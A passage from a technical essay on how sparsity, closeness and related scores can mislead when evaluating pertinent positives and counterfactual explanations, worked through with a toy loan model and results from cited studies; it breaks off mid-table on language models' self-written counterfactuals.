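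Artelt and Hammer excluded the class with empty explanations from their experiments, so it doesn't inflate the averages. For house prices with logistic regression, the average sparsity was 8 out of 9 and the average closeness after phase one was 0.53. If half the houses belonged to the excluded class, including them would improve these figures to 8.5 and 0.27, even though the added explanations would all be empty.

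With two classes, as for house prices and breast tumours, the exclusion also limits the averages to explanations for only one class. The three models may disagree about the class of the all-baseline input, in which case the breast-cancer scores could describe malignant tumours for one model and benign tumours for another. Anyone comparing such averages needs to know which inputs the researchers left out, and how many.

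### The choice of baseline

Suppose the bank moves the income baseline from 0 to 0.6 to compare applicants with its existing borrowers, who earn more than the average applicant. Someone at the new baseline has a total of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the bank approves the loan. The best pertinent positive for applicant A is now empty, although neither A nor the model has changed, while R now gets an explanation.

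A baseline below the average is just as easy to justify. Incomes usually have a long upper tail, which puts the median below the average, for example at −0.3. These are the smallest pertinent positives under each baseline, with kept features at their original values:

| Income baseline | Decision at the baseline | For A | For R |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (median) | rejected | income | empty |
| 0 (average) | rejected | income, or savings | empty |
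| 0.6 (existing borrowers) | approved | empty | income, or savings |

With the median as the baseline, A's savings alone are no longer enough, because the total is −0.1. Artelt and Hammer used the average in their experiments, while the 2019 method of Dhurandhar and colleagues uses the median by default. Two ordinary choices of baseline can therefore produce different explanations.

Sun and colleagues avoid empty explanations by requiring the reference to get the opposite prediction, so each class needs its own reference. This works for both A and R. But it measures approvals and rejections from different references, so a lower average count for one group doesn't necessarily mean that the model's decisions about that group are simpler.

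The baseline also determines which parts of an image count as present. Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the black background of a handwritten digit as the absence of a signal, which is reasonable. For colour images, they suggest using the most common or the median pixel value as the baseline. In a photograph that is mostly sky, a car of the same blue would then count as absent.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn that a baseline's usefulness depends heavily on the value chosen. Testing against several baselines reduces this dependence, but they consider such testing impractical for broad domains. They regard some language models as an exception, because these models are trained to handle a mask token that stands for a missing word.

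### Values the input never had

For applicant B, the two-phase algorithm returned only an income of 0.5, with a closeness of 0.3. This result is valid, but it is wrong as an explanation of why B got the loan, because it includes an income that B doesn't have and omits B's savings.

L1 ignores the direction of a deviation, so it treats a reduction in income the same as an increase. After phase one, A's explanation scores 0.5 because it reduces A's income from 1 to 0.5. This reduction is harmless, since it only shows that A had more income than necessary. B's explanation has a better score of 0.3, but it raises B's income, which shows that B had too little.

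For a two-class linear model, one can recover the direction from the scores. Phase two either restores the single kept feature completely, as it did for A, or can't move it at all, as with B. With a tolerance of 0, any deviation that remains after phase two must therefore come from values the inputs never had.

This is one possible reason phase two brought no gain for breast cancer with logistic regression. If so, the explanations contained values on average 0.89 standard deviations more extreme than those of the tumours they described. This is only an inference from the scores, and it may be more likely that phase two failed.

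Either way, the explanations had a defect that neither score measures. Phase one uses only the model and the class, and the evaluation covered only one of the two classes. If phase two changed nothing, every tumour explained with the same trained model got the same feature at the same value as its explanation. Such an explanation contains nothing about the individual tumour, even though its sparsity of 29 out of 30 looks excellent.

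### Overlap with the pertinent negative

Artelt and Hammer also counted how many of the features kept by each pertinent positive were changed by the pertinent negative. They argue that this overlap should be small, because two explanations that use the same features are less informative together. They describe the overlap they found as relatively small.

The overlap can't be larger than the number of kept features, so a small count may simply mean that there were few features to share. Subtracting the sparsity from the total number of features gives the number kept, assuming that no original value was exactly average:

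| Data | Model | Features − sparsity = kept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Logistic regression | 4 − 3.00 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Iris | QDA | 4 − 1.38 = 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Iris | GLVQ | 4 − 3.00 = 1.00 | 0.00 |
| House prices | Logistic regression | 9 − 8.00 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| House prices | QDA | 9 − 5.68 = 3.32 | 3.32 |
| House prices | GLVQ | 9 − 8.00 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | 30 − 29.00 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
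| Breast cancer | QDA | 30 − 17.38 = 12.62 | 12.62 |
| Breast cancer | GLVQ | 30 − 29.00 = 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Wine | Logistic regression | 13 − 12.00 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wine | QDA | 13 − 7.70 = 5.30 | 5.30 |
| Wine | GLVQ | 13 − 11.45 = 1.55 | 1.10 |

In all eight rows for logistic regression and QDA, the average overlap equals the average number of kept features. The overlap can't exceed the number of kept features for any input, so it must have been complete for practically every input. With GLVQ, the overlap was complete for house prices, about 71% for wine and close to zero for the other two datasets.

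For a linear model with two classes, total overlap is almost unavoidable because phase one keeps the feature with the largest weight, and the counterfactual with the lowest L1 score changes that same feature. For example, A's pertinent positive keeps income, and the closest counterfactual lowers A's income by slightly more than 1.75. The overlap for QDA may have a different cause. If its pertinent negatives changed nearly every feature, they would overlap with any pertinent positive, but the published scores don't include the number of changed features.

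By Artelt and Hammer's own criterion, most of these pairs of explanations are uninformative. That may be too harsh, because A learns two separate facts about income, that it alone was enough for approval and that a large enough fall in it would have prevented approval. But the results don't support the claim that the two explanations share very few features.

### Sets too small to recognise

Artelt and Hammer also applied their method to images of handwritten digits, using a linear classifier. The sparsest pertinent positives did not look like digits. A few pixels were often enough, and sometimes none were needed. When the researchers required the pertinent positives to lie where real digits are common, they became recognisable. This reduced their closeness, which the researchers consider less important when the aim is a plausible explanation.

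Dhurandhar and colleagues had found something similar in 2018. They generated pertinent positives for digits with and without an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical images. When the autoencoder is used, a penalty on its reconstruction error favours results that resemble real digits. For one image of a 2, the version without the autoencoder kept a small part of the tail, while the version with it kept a thicker tail and more of the curve. The larger sets contained all the pixels of the smaller ones, and the classifier was equally confident in both. The researchers judged the larger sets easier to interpret, although these sets would have a worse L0 score. They relied on their own impression of the images and did not test this with users.

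A tiny set of pixels may still describe the classifier accurately. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They masked pixels in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, starting with those that mattered least to the model. One network classified 92.5% of the full images correctly, and did equally well with only the 5% of pixels that remained. With a random 5%, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among the dataset's ten classes. Four people who saw the selected 5% averaged 19% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who see the full images.

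New networks trained only on the selected pixels also reached about 92% on test images reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. However, the selection relied on the original model's predictions, so the positions of the remaining pixels could reveal something about the class and help the new networks classify the images.

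In larger photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the sufficient pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation has to look nonsensical, and that a method that favours sensible-looking explanations may mislead people about the model. This is a serious objection to using an autoencoder. The thicker tail of the 2 is easier to read, but the classifier didn't need it. The unreadable set of pixels is more useful to someone checking the model for faults, but it may be of little help to someone who wants to understand a decision.

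The size of a sufficient set alone is also not a reliable sign that the model has misclassified an image. Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified images had larger sufficient sets than misclassified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the opposite for all 15 ImageNet models they tested. The two studies used different models, data and definitions of "sufficient". Carter and colleagues required the model to reach a chosen confidence level, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the original class remain the top prediction.

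The second requirement can be very weak when there are a thousand classes. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a model recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set preserved the class with a confidence of only 0.04. Their method needed 82% of the image to restore the original confidence.

The size of the set also depends on the model. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, the average set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNext model to 25% for an older Inception model. Larger models tended to need fewer pixels, which the researchers think may be a sign of overfitting. They mostly avoid the word "explanation", because it is not obvious that such small sets would explain much to a person.

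*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models given few-shot prompts, which include worked examples of the task. On average, the models still produced equivalent output with 65% of the prompt's characters removed. The percentage was highest for the two models with about 70 billion parameters, at 86% and 79%. It did not always rise with size, since it was 68% for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and only 44% for a Mistral model with 24 billion.

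### Two meanings of sufficient

A pertinent positive is only guaranteed to be sufficient when the other features are at baseline. A's income is enough for the loan if savings, years in the job and credit history are all average. But with savings of −1.5 and the other two features at their averages, the total would be −0.5 and the bank would reject A. An applicant told "your income was enough" could easily take it to mean that the income would be enough whatever the other features were.

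The second sense usually requires many more features. If no feature can be more than three standard deviations from its average, A must keep income, savings and one of the other two. Without this limit, A must keep all four. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues note that researchers often criticise this strict definition for producing very large or uninformative explanations. A common compromise is to require that the prediction stay the same with at least a given probability when the other features vary.

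This probability can separate explanations that have identical scores. Suppose the four features vary independently and each follows a normal distribution. If A's income stays at 1 and the other features vary, the total averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the bank approves the loan 75% of the time:

| What stays fixed | Sparsity | Closeness | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's income at 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
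| A's savings at 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 59% |
| A's income at 1 and savings at 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 99% |
| B's savings at 3 | 3 | 0 | 81% |
| B's income, raised to 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 50% |

If no features are fixed, the chance of approval is 34%. A's income and A's savings have the same sparsity and closeness scores, but income is the more dependable reason. Keeping both makes the outcome nearly certain but worsens the sparsity score. The made-up income that the two-phase algorithm assigns to B is enough only half the time.

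A set of features can be sufficient for a prediction with the rest at baseline, yet restoring more of the original input can change that prediction. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was enough for a classifier to recognise a ladybird. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20), the prediction changed to a young newt, although the classifier recognised the whole photograph as a ladybird.

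The same can happen with the bank's formula. Suppose an applicant has an income of 0.6, savings of −0.5, 0.5 for years in the job and an average credit history. Income alone gives a total of 0.2, so the loan is approved. Adding the low savings lowers the total to −0.3, and adding the years in the job brings it back to 0.2. The smallest pertinent positive keeps only income, so it doesn't show that the low savings would have led to a rejection without the years in the job.

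Bassan, Eliav and Gur measured how much the meaning of "sufficient" matters in practice. They took small sets of pixels from images of handwritten digits, averaging 2.35% of each image, and tested the same sets in three ways:

| What happens to the other pixels | Sets that preserve the class |
|---|---|
| Small changes, chosen to alter the class | 98% |
| Random values | 91% |
| All set to zero | 46% |

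The first test resembles the strict definition, but it lets each pixel change by only 0.12. If changes that small don't alter an image's class, even an empty set would pass, so the 98% result may be due more to the network's robustness than to the chosen pixels. Only the last test applies to pertinent positives with a baseline of zero, and more than half the sets failed it.

The same researchers then trained separate networks to produce sets for each test. The sets averaged 0.65% of the pixels when the remaining pixels took random values and 23.69% when they were set to zero. The researchers suspect that setting so many pixels to zero creates images unlike any the network normally handles. For film reviews, random replacement instead required the larger sets, about 50% of the text compared with about 29% for mask tokens. An L0 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced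 the features left out of the set.

Another way to strengthen a pertinent positive is to require that its features also be necessary. Kelly and Chockler call a set "complete" if the class stays the same when everything else is masked and changes when the set itself is masked. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses this definition alongside the ordinary one. The smallest pertinent positive for A has one feature. The smallest complete set has three, such as income, savings and years in the job, because A would still get the loan if any two features fell to the average.

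## Good scores for unrealistic or fragile counterfactuals

Like pertinent positives, counterfactuals can score well while describing cases that never occur. A search for the closest counterfactual uses only the model's predictions and the distance from the original input. The training data may affect the distance through a divisor such as the MAD, but a divisor is computed for each feature separately, so it doesn't capture which values occur together. R's closest counterfactual raises income from −0.5 to 0.75 and leaves savings at −0.5. Its scores are the same whether such applicants are common or the bank has never had one.

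A classifier also assigns a class to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training determines the boundary between the classes where there are data, but the boundary's position elsewhere is largely accidental. The nearest point across the boundary can easily lie in a region without training data.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, to change a model's prediction. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for one is essentially searching for a counterfactual. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Adversarial attacks and counterfactual searches differ mainly in their choice of distance, since most attacks favour small changes to many features.

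Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original input. They also think counterfactuals for images will not be reliable without further research.

A simple calculation shows why images are so vulnerable. Suppose a grey photograph has 784 pixels of medium brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and its total has to rise by 1 to change the class:

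| Change | L0 | L1 | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.013, each in the direction that helps | 784 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 25 scattered pixels by 0.4, each in the direction that helps | 25 | 10 | 2.0 |
| An object redrawn: 125 pixels by 0.4, of which 75 help and 50 hurt | 125 | 50 | 4.5 |

The first change is invisible, and the second looks like dust. Only the third changes what the photograph shows, but it has the worst L1 score and Euclidean distance, and a worse L0 score than the second. The first change has a high L0 score only if the count is exact. With a tolerance of 0.02, its score is 0. One paper that Wachter and colleagues cite describes attacks that change a single pixel, which gives the best L0 score a valid counterfactual can have.

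### How the scores rank altered images

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested which measures reward such changes. They compared three methods:

- The gradient method is the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, with an L1 distance.
- The prototype method also uses gradients, but steers the search towards a typical example of the target class.
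- The generative method, from the researchers' own earlier work, uses a model that can produce new images. Its changes are larger but look more realistic.

The experiments used three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CelebA-HQ contains photographs of faces, and the counterfactuals had to add or remove makeup. FakeMNIST assigns random labels to MNIST images and encodes each label in ten pixels in the top-left corner, so the digit is irrelevant to the label.

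The researchers measured distance as the L1 score plus the Euclidean distance. They also trained a second classifier and recorded how often it agreed with the first about the class of the counterfactual. A change that exploits the quirks of one model should rarely work on another. A third measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the counterfactuals as a group with real images. Low is better for distance and FID, and high is better for agreement:

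| Dataset | Method | Distance | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Gradient | 11.6 | 252.5 | 88% |
| FakeMNIST | Prototype | 47.4 | 310.0 | 56% |
| FakeMNIST | Generative | 6.8 | 0.1 | 100% |
| MNIST | Gradient | 16.1 | 50.2 | 73% |
| MNIST | Prototype | 42.8 | 308.4 | 38% |
| MNIST | Generative | 99.2 | 90.7 | 93% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 147.0 | 205.6 | 83% |
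| CelebA-HQ | Prototype | 344.0 | 484.1 | 33% |
| CelebA-HQ | Generative | 684.3 | 98.4 | 90% |

On FakeMNIST, a correct counterfactual only has to alter the pixels in the corner, and the generative method rightly gets the lower distance. On the other two datasets, the gradient method gets the lower distance, but its changes resemble adversarial examples. In one example, two counterfactuals are meant to turn a seven into a nine. The distance for the one that still looks like a seven is about a tenth of the distance for the one that looks like a nine.

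FID also wrongly gave the gradient method a better score than the generative one on MNIST, but not on CelebA-HQ. Two further measures of realism, IM1 and IM2, depend on how well autoencoders can reconstruct the counterfactual. The generative method scored best on both measures on MNIST, but on CelebA-HQ the methods' scores were nearly the same. IM2 also gave an almost black image a better score than a legible eight, presumably because a black image contains little to reconstruct.

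The second classifier was harder to fool, but its classifications depend on how it was trained. When the researchers rescaled the MNIST pixel values and retrained the classifier, its agreement on the same gradient-method counterfactuals fell from 73% to 48%.

For images with several labels, Hvilshøj and colleagues also proposed a separate classifier for each label. Adding makeup to a face can reasonably change the prediction for lipstick but shouldn't change the one for smiling. The generative method followed this pattern, while the prototype method changed the predictions less for every label. This suggests that the prototype method's changes worked mainly on the model it targeted.

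The experiment is better evidence about the measures than about the methods, because the generative method explained a different network from the other two. Hvilshøj and colleagues consider distance useful for comparing methods only if those methods do equally well on realism and on the tests with other classifiers.

### Pixels and time steps as units

The difficulty arises partly because both scores treat each pixel as a feature. Unlike an income, a pixel has meaning only together with its neighbours. If a digit contains a vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. L0 and L1 are then both 40, even though the digit looks the same. Adding a ten-pixel line that turns a 5 into a 6 gives only 10 on both scores.

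Time steps have the same problem. An hourly record of electricity use over a week has 168 values. If everyone gets up an hour later, nearly all of these values change, although people changed only one thing about their routine. A counterfactual that adds a single spike above the grid's capacity is unrealistic, but it has an L0 score of 1 because it changes only one value.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, prefer sparsity in features that people recognise. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, they would rather change the mouth clearly than alter many unrelated pixels faintly, even if the faint change is smaller. To score sparsity, they convert each face into 40 attributes, such as smiling or blond hair, and compare the largest change in any attribute with the average change in the others. The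 score requires another model to recognise the attributes, and it misses any change that none of them covers.

Another approach is to replace the distance with a measure designed to reflect how similar images look to people. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports two such measures alongside L1 and Euclidean distances.

Requiring realistic images doesn't rule out adversarial changes. Bender and colleagues tested three methods that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep their results realistic. They gave the counterfactuals to a second network, which they had trained to imitate the original classifier. For blond hair, only 80%, 64% and 52% of the three methods' counterfactuals also changed the second network's prediction. The researchers' own method reached 98%, but it had an advantage because it searches for counterfactuals using a similar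 imitation of the classifier.

As with pertinent positives, realism can hide a model's faults. Bender and colleagues prefer a poor image that reveals a classifier's reliance on the background to a convincing one that doesn't.

### Four methods on tabular data

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) compared four methods on five tabular datasets, using a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network. For each combination, they explained each of 20 cases five times. The methods were DiCE, the 2017 method, the prototype method and Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the original input until the class changes, then tries to undo unnecessary changes. For the three datasets with categorical features, the published results cover only DiCE and the prototype method.

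These are the average scores for the decision tree on the diabetes data, which has eight features. The last column describes counterfactuals for a 34-year-old woman whom the tree had classified as diabetic:

| Method | L0 | L1 (scaled features) | Main changes for the 34-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 1.25 | 0.04 | age 39 |
| DiCE | 1.53 | 0.63 | skin thickness 9.9 instead of 33 |
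| Prototype | 6.58 | 2.51 | – |
| 2017 method | 8.00 | 5.17 | age 81, body mass index 67, 17 pregnancies instead of 7 |

Growing Spheres had the best scores, but its counterfactual implies that the woman would not have diabetes if she were five years older. Moreira and colleagues conclude that methods driven only by closeness don't provide meaningful explanations, and that closeness and sparsity by themselves are poor indicators of quality. They prefer DiCE because it can hold features such as age fixed.

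This property is called plausibility. A 39-year-old with otherwise identical values may closely resemble real patients, but the counterfactual is useless as advice because nobody can choose their age. It may still be an accurate and useful description of the tree, since it shows that the tree treats five more years of age as evidence against diabetes.

The counterfactual with an age of 81 is weaker evidence against closeness. Growing Spheres found a valid counterfactual only five years away, so a search that minimised distance would not have produced this one. Moreira and colleagues attribute the result to the route that the 2017 method takes through the tree. A simpler explanation is that the search failed because a decision tree's prediction is constant between splits, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow.

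They also conclude that the type of model makes no difference. But on the breast-cancer data, the 2017 method's scores are identical to two decimals for all three models, as are the prototype method's. The model may not have affected these searches at all.

The basic version of *NICE* guarantees a realistic counterfactual by returning a real case unchanged, but that case may differ from the original input in many features. The other versions aim for sparsity, closeness or plausibility, and in tests on 40 datasets, plausibility traded off against closeness or sparsity.

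### Setbacks while following the advice

R's closest counterfactual has a total of exactly 0, which leaves no margin. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that optimal counterfactuals in general leave no margin. If a person falls short on any of the features to be changed, and doesn't exceed the target on another, the model no longer gives the desired class. Otherwise, the point they reached would be a valid counterfactual closer to the original input, and the first one would not have been optimal.

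R can always repair such a setback. If R's income rises by 1.15 instead of 1.25, another 0.1 is enough. A change in a feature that the explanation keeps fixed can be more serious. Suppose R's income can't rise by more than 1.25, and R can't improve anything else. If R's savings then fall by 0.1, the total is −0.1 and R can't get the loan. Because a sparse counterfactual changes fewer features, it depends on more of them staying the same.

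Virgolin and Fracaros annotated five datasets with realistic setbacks, such as saving 10% less than planned or a court delay that makes a prisoner two years older. They then randomly disturbed the counterfactuals. On the reoffending data, disturbing features that the counterfactual had left unchanged often made it permanently unreachable. This never happened on the factory productivity data, where any feature could change in any direction.

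When the search ignored possible setbacks, the cost of reaching the counterfactual could be five to ten times what was planned, and over 100 times on the income data. The last figure is difficult to reconcile with the paper's cost formula, so the finding that the cost rises is more credible than the size of the increase. With 12 features, changing even one has a cost of at least 1/24, and changing all of them across their full ranges has a cost of 1. The combined cost of a counterfactual and its repair should therefore be at most 25 times that of the counterfactual alone.

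Searches that allowed for setbacks produced counterfactuals that generally took between one and seven times as much effort to carry out as ordinary ones if nothing went wrong. Protecting against setbacks to the features being changed was quick and worked well. For the unchanged features, the search could only test a random sample of setbacks, and this did not always help.

### When the model changes

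The bank may also retrain its model before R can act. Suppose the weight of income falls from 2 to 1.8. After a raise of 1.25, R's total is −0.15 and the bank still rejects the application. A raise of 1.5 would have given a total of 0.3, enough for approval. Both counterfactuals have an L0 score of 1, but the raise of 1.25 has the better L1 score even though it fails under the new model.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They generated counterfactuals for neural networks trained on four tabular datasets, then tested them on 200 altered versions of each network. They altered the networks in eight ways, including making small changes to the parameters, retraining on different data and retraining from a new random starting point. They measured distance as an average L1 score, with each change divided by the feature's MAD.

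A method called APΔS produced the closest counterfactuals on every dataset. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of these survived small changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% survived retraining from a new starting point. For the 2017 method, the figures were 96% and 50%. Across the four datasets, retraining from a new starting point changed only 4.6% of the test predictions. Optimal counterfactuals often lie close to the decision boundary, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also notes, so counterfactuals are much more vulnerable than ordinary cases.

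The problem was less severe on other data. Averaged over all eight kinds of alteration, 58.5% of the APΔS counterfactuals survived on the breast-cancer data, 83.5% on the diabetes data and about 95% on the other two datasets.

The most robust method, RobX, moves the counterfactual towards a training case around which the model's prediction is stable. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived in every test, but its stricter version also produced the most distant ones. Distance alone doesn't make a counterfactual robust, though. Returning a nearby training case of the desired class gave counterfactuals about as distant as those of the robust methods, but on three datasets they were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to survive. On one credit dataset, making RobX stricter raised the distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the counterfactuals more robust.

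*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user choose how strongly a set of plausible models must agree on the new class. Requiring more agreement moves the counterfactual further from the decision boundary and the original input. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) combines robustness with plausibility by searching for counterfactuals that resemble the data and get confident, low-variance predictions.

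### When one change causes another

L0 and L1 don't account for how changing one feature affects others. Suppose R gets the raise of 1.25 by moving to a new employer, and years in the job fall from 0 to −1 as a result. The counterfactual has an L0 score of 1, but two features actually change. R's total is −1, so the bank rejects the application even though R made the recommended change.

Dependence between features can also make a change look harder than it is. If savings rise by 0.4 for each unit of income, a raise of 1.04 is enough, because it also increases savings by 0.42. Comparing R's features before and after gives an L0 score of 2 and an L1 score of 1.46, although R only had to get the raise.

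Research on interventions by Karimi and others distinguishes what a person does from what changes as a result. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) adopts a classification from this research. Some features, such as a bank balance, can change freely, some, such as race, must stay fixed, and some, such as a credit score, change only as a consequence of other changes. Under this approach, the distance should include only the features the person acts on, and a causal model should determine how the others change.

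Virgolin and Fracaros acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent features. If features are causally linked, disturbing one also disturbs those that depend on it, which makes it harder to separate the features to be changed from those to be left alone.

Wachter and colleagues defend independent changes for one purpose, which is helping people check their data for errors. If someone typed R's income incorrectly, the recorded savings would not change to match. They suggest modelling such errors with a Laplace distribution, under which the probability of an error δᵢ in feature i is proportional to exp(−|δᵢ| / bᵢ), where bᵢ is the typical size of an error. For independent errors, the probabilities multiply:

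probability of all the errors ∝ exp(−Σᵢ |δᵢ| / bᵢ)

The most probable set of errors that would explain the decision is therefore the one with the lowest weighted L1 score. This is a good justification for L1, but the weights should depend on how large errors tend to be. The MAD measures how much people differ, which may have little to do with the size of typing errors.

Wachter and colleagues add, correctly, that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. But they also want counterfactuals to help people get a different decision in future, and assuming independence is much harder to defend for that purpose.

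### Distances that take account of the data

Even without a causal model, a distance can reflect which features tend to vary together. Moreira and colleagues include one such measure in their comparison, the Mahalanobis distance:

√((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. If income and savings usually rise together, raising both is a shorter move than raising one and leaving the other behind. Suppose their correlation among the bank's applicants is 0.8 and the other features are uncorrelated:

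| Rise in income, savings, years, credit history | L0 | L1 | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 0, 0, 0 (lowest L1) | 1 | 1.25 | 2.08 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (lowest Euclidean distance) | 4 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.74, 0.69, 0.26, 0.13 (lowest Mahalanobis distance) | 4 | 1.83 | 0.81 |

The counterfactual with the best L0 and L1 scores has the worst Mahalanobis distance of the three.

A typical change can still lead to an untypical case, particularly if the original input was unusual. Williams and colleagues therefore treat the original input and the counterfactual as two related cases from the same population. A number α between 0 and 1 determines how closely the two resemble each other. If the data follows a normal distribution with mean μ, and we ignore the desired prediction for the moment, the counterfactual also follows a normal distribution:

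mean: μ + α(x − μ)

covariance: (1 − α²) Σ

The counterfactual stays near the original input when α is close to 1 and could be almost any case in the population when α is close to 0. Adding the desired prediction then favours cases that the model assigns to the right class. Williams and colleagues contrast this with the usual search, which considers only distance from the original input and can return a counterfactual in a region with almost no data.

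This approach gives up sparsity because, for any α below 1, the most likely counterfactual is closer to the average than the original is, even on features the model ignores. If the bank also recorded height, which has no influence on the loan, an applicant two standard deviations taller than average would be only one standard deviation taller in the counterfactual with α = 0.5. Williams and colleagues can hold a feature fixed by making its original and counterfactual values perfectly correlated, but someone has to decide which features to fix.

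Such distances also require a good estimate of how the features vary together, which someone who can only query the model doesn't have. They also combine the features, so you can't read off each one's contribution as you can with L1.

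## Comparing methods with average scores

Researchers usually compare methods by averaging each method's scores over a set of test cases. *FlowCF* averages over the valid counterfactuals only, which is a sensible way to describe one method. But when two methods fail on different cases, their averages are taken over different cases.

### Missing failures

Suppose method A finds counterfactuals only for the easy half of the test cases, while method B finds them for every case:

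| Method | L1, easy half | L1, hard half | Average L1 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | none found | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 100% |

A's average is half of B's, even though the two methods are equally close in the cases that both solve. The fix is to average over only those cases, which gives 0.5 for each method, and to report the success rates next to that figure.

This happens in real comparisons. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, tested 27 methods on up to 50 cases per dataset. These are three of their results for COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, with Euclidean distances averaged over the valid counterfactuals:

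| Method | Valid, linear model | Distance, linear model | Valid, neural network | Distance, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational | 10% | 0.119 | 80% | 0.444 |
| 2017 method | 100% | 0.162 | 74% | 0.070 |
| CoGS | 100% | 0.169 | 100% | 0.216 |

Of the methods tested on the linear model, Gravitational has the lowest average distance, but that average comes from about five people. The 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues seems to get closer on a neural network, while CoGS, the method of Virgolin and Fracaros, gets further away. This may be partly because the 2017 method no longer solves a quarter of the cases. Similarly, *CEL* reports that AReS, which looks for one rule that works for everybody, produces closer counterfactuals "when successful", but on census income data it succeeded for only 17% of people.

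Including the failures in the average doesn't solve the problem, because candidates that barely change score well for closeness, as with ForecastCF. Isa and colleagues say this is why DiCE scored 0.917 for closeness on their breast-cancer data, slightly better than their own method's 0.900, although only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid. To correct for this, they multiply closeness by validity, which gives DiCE 0.305. But that product makes sense only if 0.917 is the average for valid counterfactuals alone. If it covers all 60 patients, and the 40 failures were identical to the original inputs, the 20 valid counterfactuals must have averaged 0.75, which is worse than 0.900 but far better than 0.305.

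Shared cases work best for comparing two methods at a time. With many methods, the cases that all of them solve may be few and unusually easy. Including Gravitational in the comparison on COMPAS would leave at most five shared cases.

*A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021) avoids this by ranking the methods on each case, with failures in last place, and averaging the ranks. In the example above, A and B tie on the easy half, so each gets a rank of 1.5. On the hard half, B gets 1 and A gets 2. B's average rank is 1.25 and A's is 1.75, so B correctly comes out ahead. However, a method may rank well for closeness only because it rarely fails, and ranks ignore the size of the differences.

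In the time-series tests in *Multi-SpaCE* (2025), some methods found valid counterfactuals for fewer than 10% of the cases on some datasets. The paper attributes this to treating validity as one more score to improve instead of a condition that every result must meet.

### Counterfactuals that language models write about themselves

Many search methods can test a candidate on the model before returning it. A language model explaining its own prediction usually can't do this, so it has to guess which change would alter the prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025).

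The researchers built three datasets that contain every combination of two to four features: 1,920 people described by age and education, 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients. Each model first classified every entry, for example by whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. These classifications showed the model's complete decision boundary, so the researchers could look up the nearest valid counterfactual for each entry. The model then wrote its own counterfactual and classified it in a new conversation, without seeing its earlier answer.

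The researchers measured how much further each counterfactual went than necessary:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, nearest valid counterfactual)

Here d is the Gower distance, which is at most 1. They averaged the excess over the valid counterfactuals only. They also recorded how often the model found a nearest valid counterfactual exactly, as a share of all entries. One prompt simply asked for a counterfactual, and the other asked for the smallest possible change. These are the results for o3:

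| Prompt | Measure | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any change | Excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
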